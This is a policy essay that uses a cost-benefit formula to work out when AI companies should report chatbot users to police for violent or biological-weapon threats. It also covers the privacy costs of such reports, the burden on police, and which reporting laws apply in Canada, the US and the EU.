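Suppose a user threatens a school, and an attack would kill eight people. At $8.75 million per life, the harm is $70 million. If a report gives the police a 20% chance of preventing the attack, B is $14 million. Let C be $50,000, the figure used earlier for sending armed police to the wrong home. The threshold is then 0.36%, or about 1 in 280. A company that followed this rule would report up to 280 harmless people for each real attacker.

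A company that refers users to the police only when p exceeds 10% is acting as if a false report cost about $1.6 million, or as if the police could prevent fewer than 1 in 100 attacks. Either belief is possible, but the company should know which one it holds. It could send the police better information if it thinks reports rarely prevent anything, and it should look for a gentler response if it thinks false reports do enormous damage.

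The threshold for biology alerts depends on the attacker's chance of success. With the lower estimate, B is the $3 million calculated earlier for stopping a real attempt, and the threshold is 1.6%, or about 1 in 60. The company needs more evidence here than for the school threat because nearly all attempts at a biological weapon would fail anyway. With the higher estimate, 1 in 10,000, the threshold drops to about 1 in 6,000. Evidence that the user has laboratory training can therefore matter as much as evidence of intent.

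### Privacy and civil liberties

People tell chatbots about things they would never do when they write fiction, describe unwanted thoughts, or vent about employers and former partners. If they learn that a conversation could lead to a police visit, some will stop telling chatbots these things, including people who would have accepted advice to get help. The formula leaves out this loss because it falls on users whom nobody reports.

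Referrals are extremely rare, but that may not reassure users, because people tend to judge this risk by the arrests they read about rather than by the odds. A better reason to think users would still confide in an AI is that therapists in many places must act on serious threats, and patients still confide in them. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, while a reviewer sees only text from a stranger. A company therefore needs stronger evidence in the text itself before it makes a referral.

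A related objection is that police would usually need a warrant to read someone's private messages, whereas a company can scan millions of conversations and volunteer what it finds. Defenders of referrals answer that the company has to look for abuse of its own product, and that police still need evidence before they can search a home or charge anyone. This answer is convincing when the company reports a specific threat. It is weaker when the criteria are looser, because a rule that no longer requires a target, a method or a date gives reviewers more room to report people who merely sound disturbing.

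False reports can also do serious harm. OpenAI has defended a high reporting threshold partly because broader alerts could cause unintended harm, according to The Standard. A visit from armed police can endanger people, especially those in a mental health crisis, and in some countries the police may be more dangerous than the user. A company that operates worldwide has to decide which governments it trusts with users' conversations. Passing a case through the FBI, as OpenAI did with the Brazilian farmer, adds a check but doesn't determine what the final recipient will do.

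The farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, an officer can't tell whether the user raised an idea or was responding to one. Sending the full relevant exchange would be fairer to the suspect and more useful to the police, though it would reveal more of a private conversation.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by taking smaller steps first. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI might temporarily pause an account after several conversations end this way. Since July it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house, and a mistaken message to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit. But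 alerting a parent would have failed in Tumbler Ridge if the parent had been unable to help, and it is dangerous when the parent is the intended victim.

### When the police get too many reports

A company that refers doubtful cases shifts work from its own reviewers to whoever receives the reports. In the worked example, about 108 catastrophic alerts a day pass the ideal second filter. Each has about an 8% chance of being real, well above the 1.6% threshold, so a company following the formula would report all of them without reading any. This would save the company 54 hours of review a day. If the police spent 20 hours on each report, they would need 2,160 hours a day, and about 100 of the 108 people reported would be harmless.

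The formula should therefore include D, the harm that investigators could have prevented with the time a report takes:

p × B > (1 − p) × C + D

If each report takes police 20 hours, and an hour of police work would otherwise prevent $5,000 of harm, D is $100,000. The threshold for the school threat then rises from about 1 in 280 to about 1 in 94. D also grows as reports pile up, because each new report delays cases that are increasingly likely to be serious.

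This has already happened with reports of child sexual abuse material. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed people at technology companies, NCMEC and law enforcement agencies for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), a study of the CyberTipline, the system companies use to report such material to NCMEC. Officers were overwhelmed by the volume, but the deeper problem was that they couldn't tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person who uploaded one illegal image, with nothing to show that one would lead nowhere and the other to someone who was abusing a child.

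The study also shows why review at the company can save the police work later. If nobody at the company has looked at a file before reporting it, US courts may require the police to get a warrant before they open it. A moderator who spends a minute looking at the file and records having done so can spare an officer hours of paperwork. Reports that omit information about the suspect also cause delays.

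The number of reports has not risen steadily since then. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun to let companies combine related reports. But AI companies are adding to the workload, and OpenAI's reports rose by about 69% in a year. If officers spent one hour on every report OpenAI filed in the first half of 2026, the work would have occupied about 160 investigators for the half-year. Some of the reports are duplicates or supplements, which reduces the work only if the recipient can recognize them quickly.

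Referrals about violence are far fewer, so OpenAI's 200 a quarter probably don't strain police forces spread across many countries. A much smaller number of biology referrals could overload the authorities, because few officers can judge whether someone's questions about a virus make sense. Besides ranking its reports, a company could help by having its own biologists summarize what the user asked and received.

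### Which laws require a report?

Global News reported in February 2026 that Canadian privacy law did not require companies to tell the police about illegal or troubling behavior. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows, but does not require, a provider to disclose a user's messages when it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. This wording may partly explain why companies look for imminent danger.

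Other laws do impose a duty, but they cover different events:

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to health | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
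| New York's RAISE Act, written to take effect in January 2027 | A similar safety incident | 72 hours |

Only the Digital Services Act clearly covers a person planning violence, and it applies to only some parts of a chatbot service. The other three laws mainly concern harm that has already happened or a dangerous failure of the model or its security. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so the Tumbler Ridge attack would have been too small to qualify. A blocked request for help with a biological weapon would not qualify either, because it caused no harm.

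Canadian politicians and researchers have proposed ways to close this gap. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national minimum threshold that every company would have to follow, and the province's attorney general has asked for changes to the Criminal Code. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* proposes bringing chatbots under a revised online safety law and argues that no Canadian regulator can currently examine decisions like OpenAI's.

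A common threshold would stop companies from choosing a lax one to save money or avoid bad publicity. But if the law punished companies for every attacker they missed and never for an unnecessary report, they would have the same reason as banks to report defensively. A regulator could reduce that incentive by auditing a random sample of the cases a company decided not to refer, and penalizing careless decisions instead of every decision that turned out badly. It would also need to check the referrals, since a company could otherwise pass the first audit by sending everything to the police.
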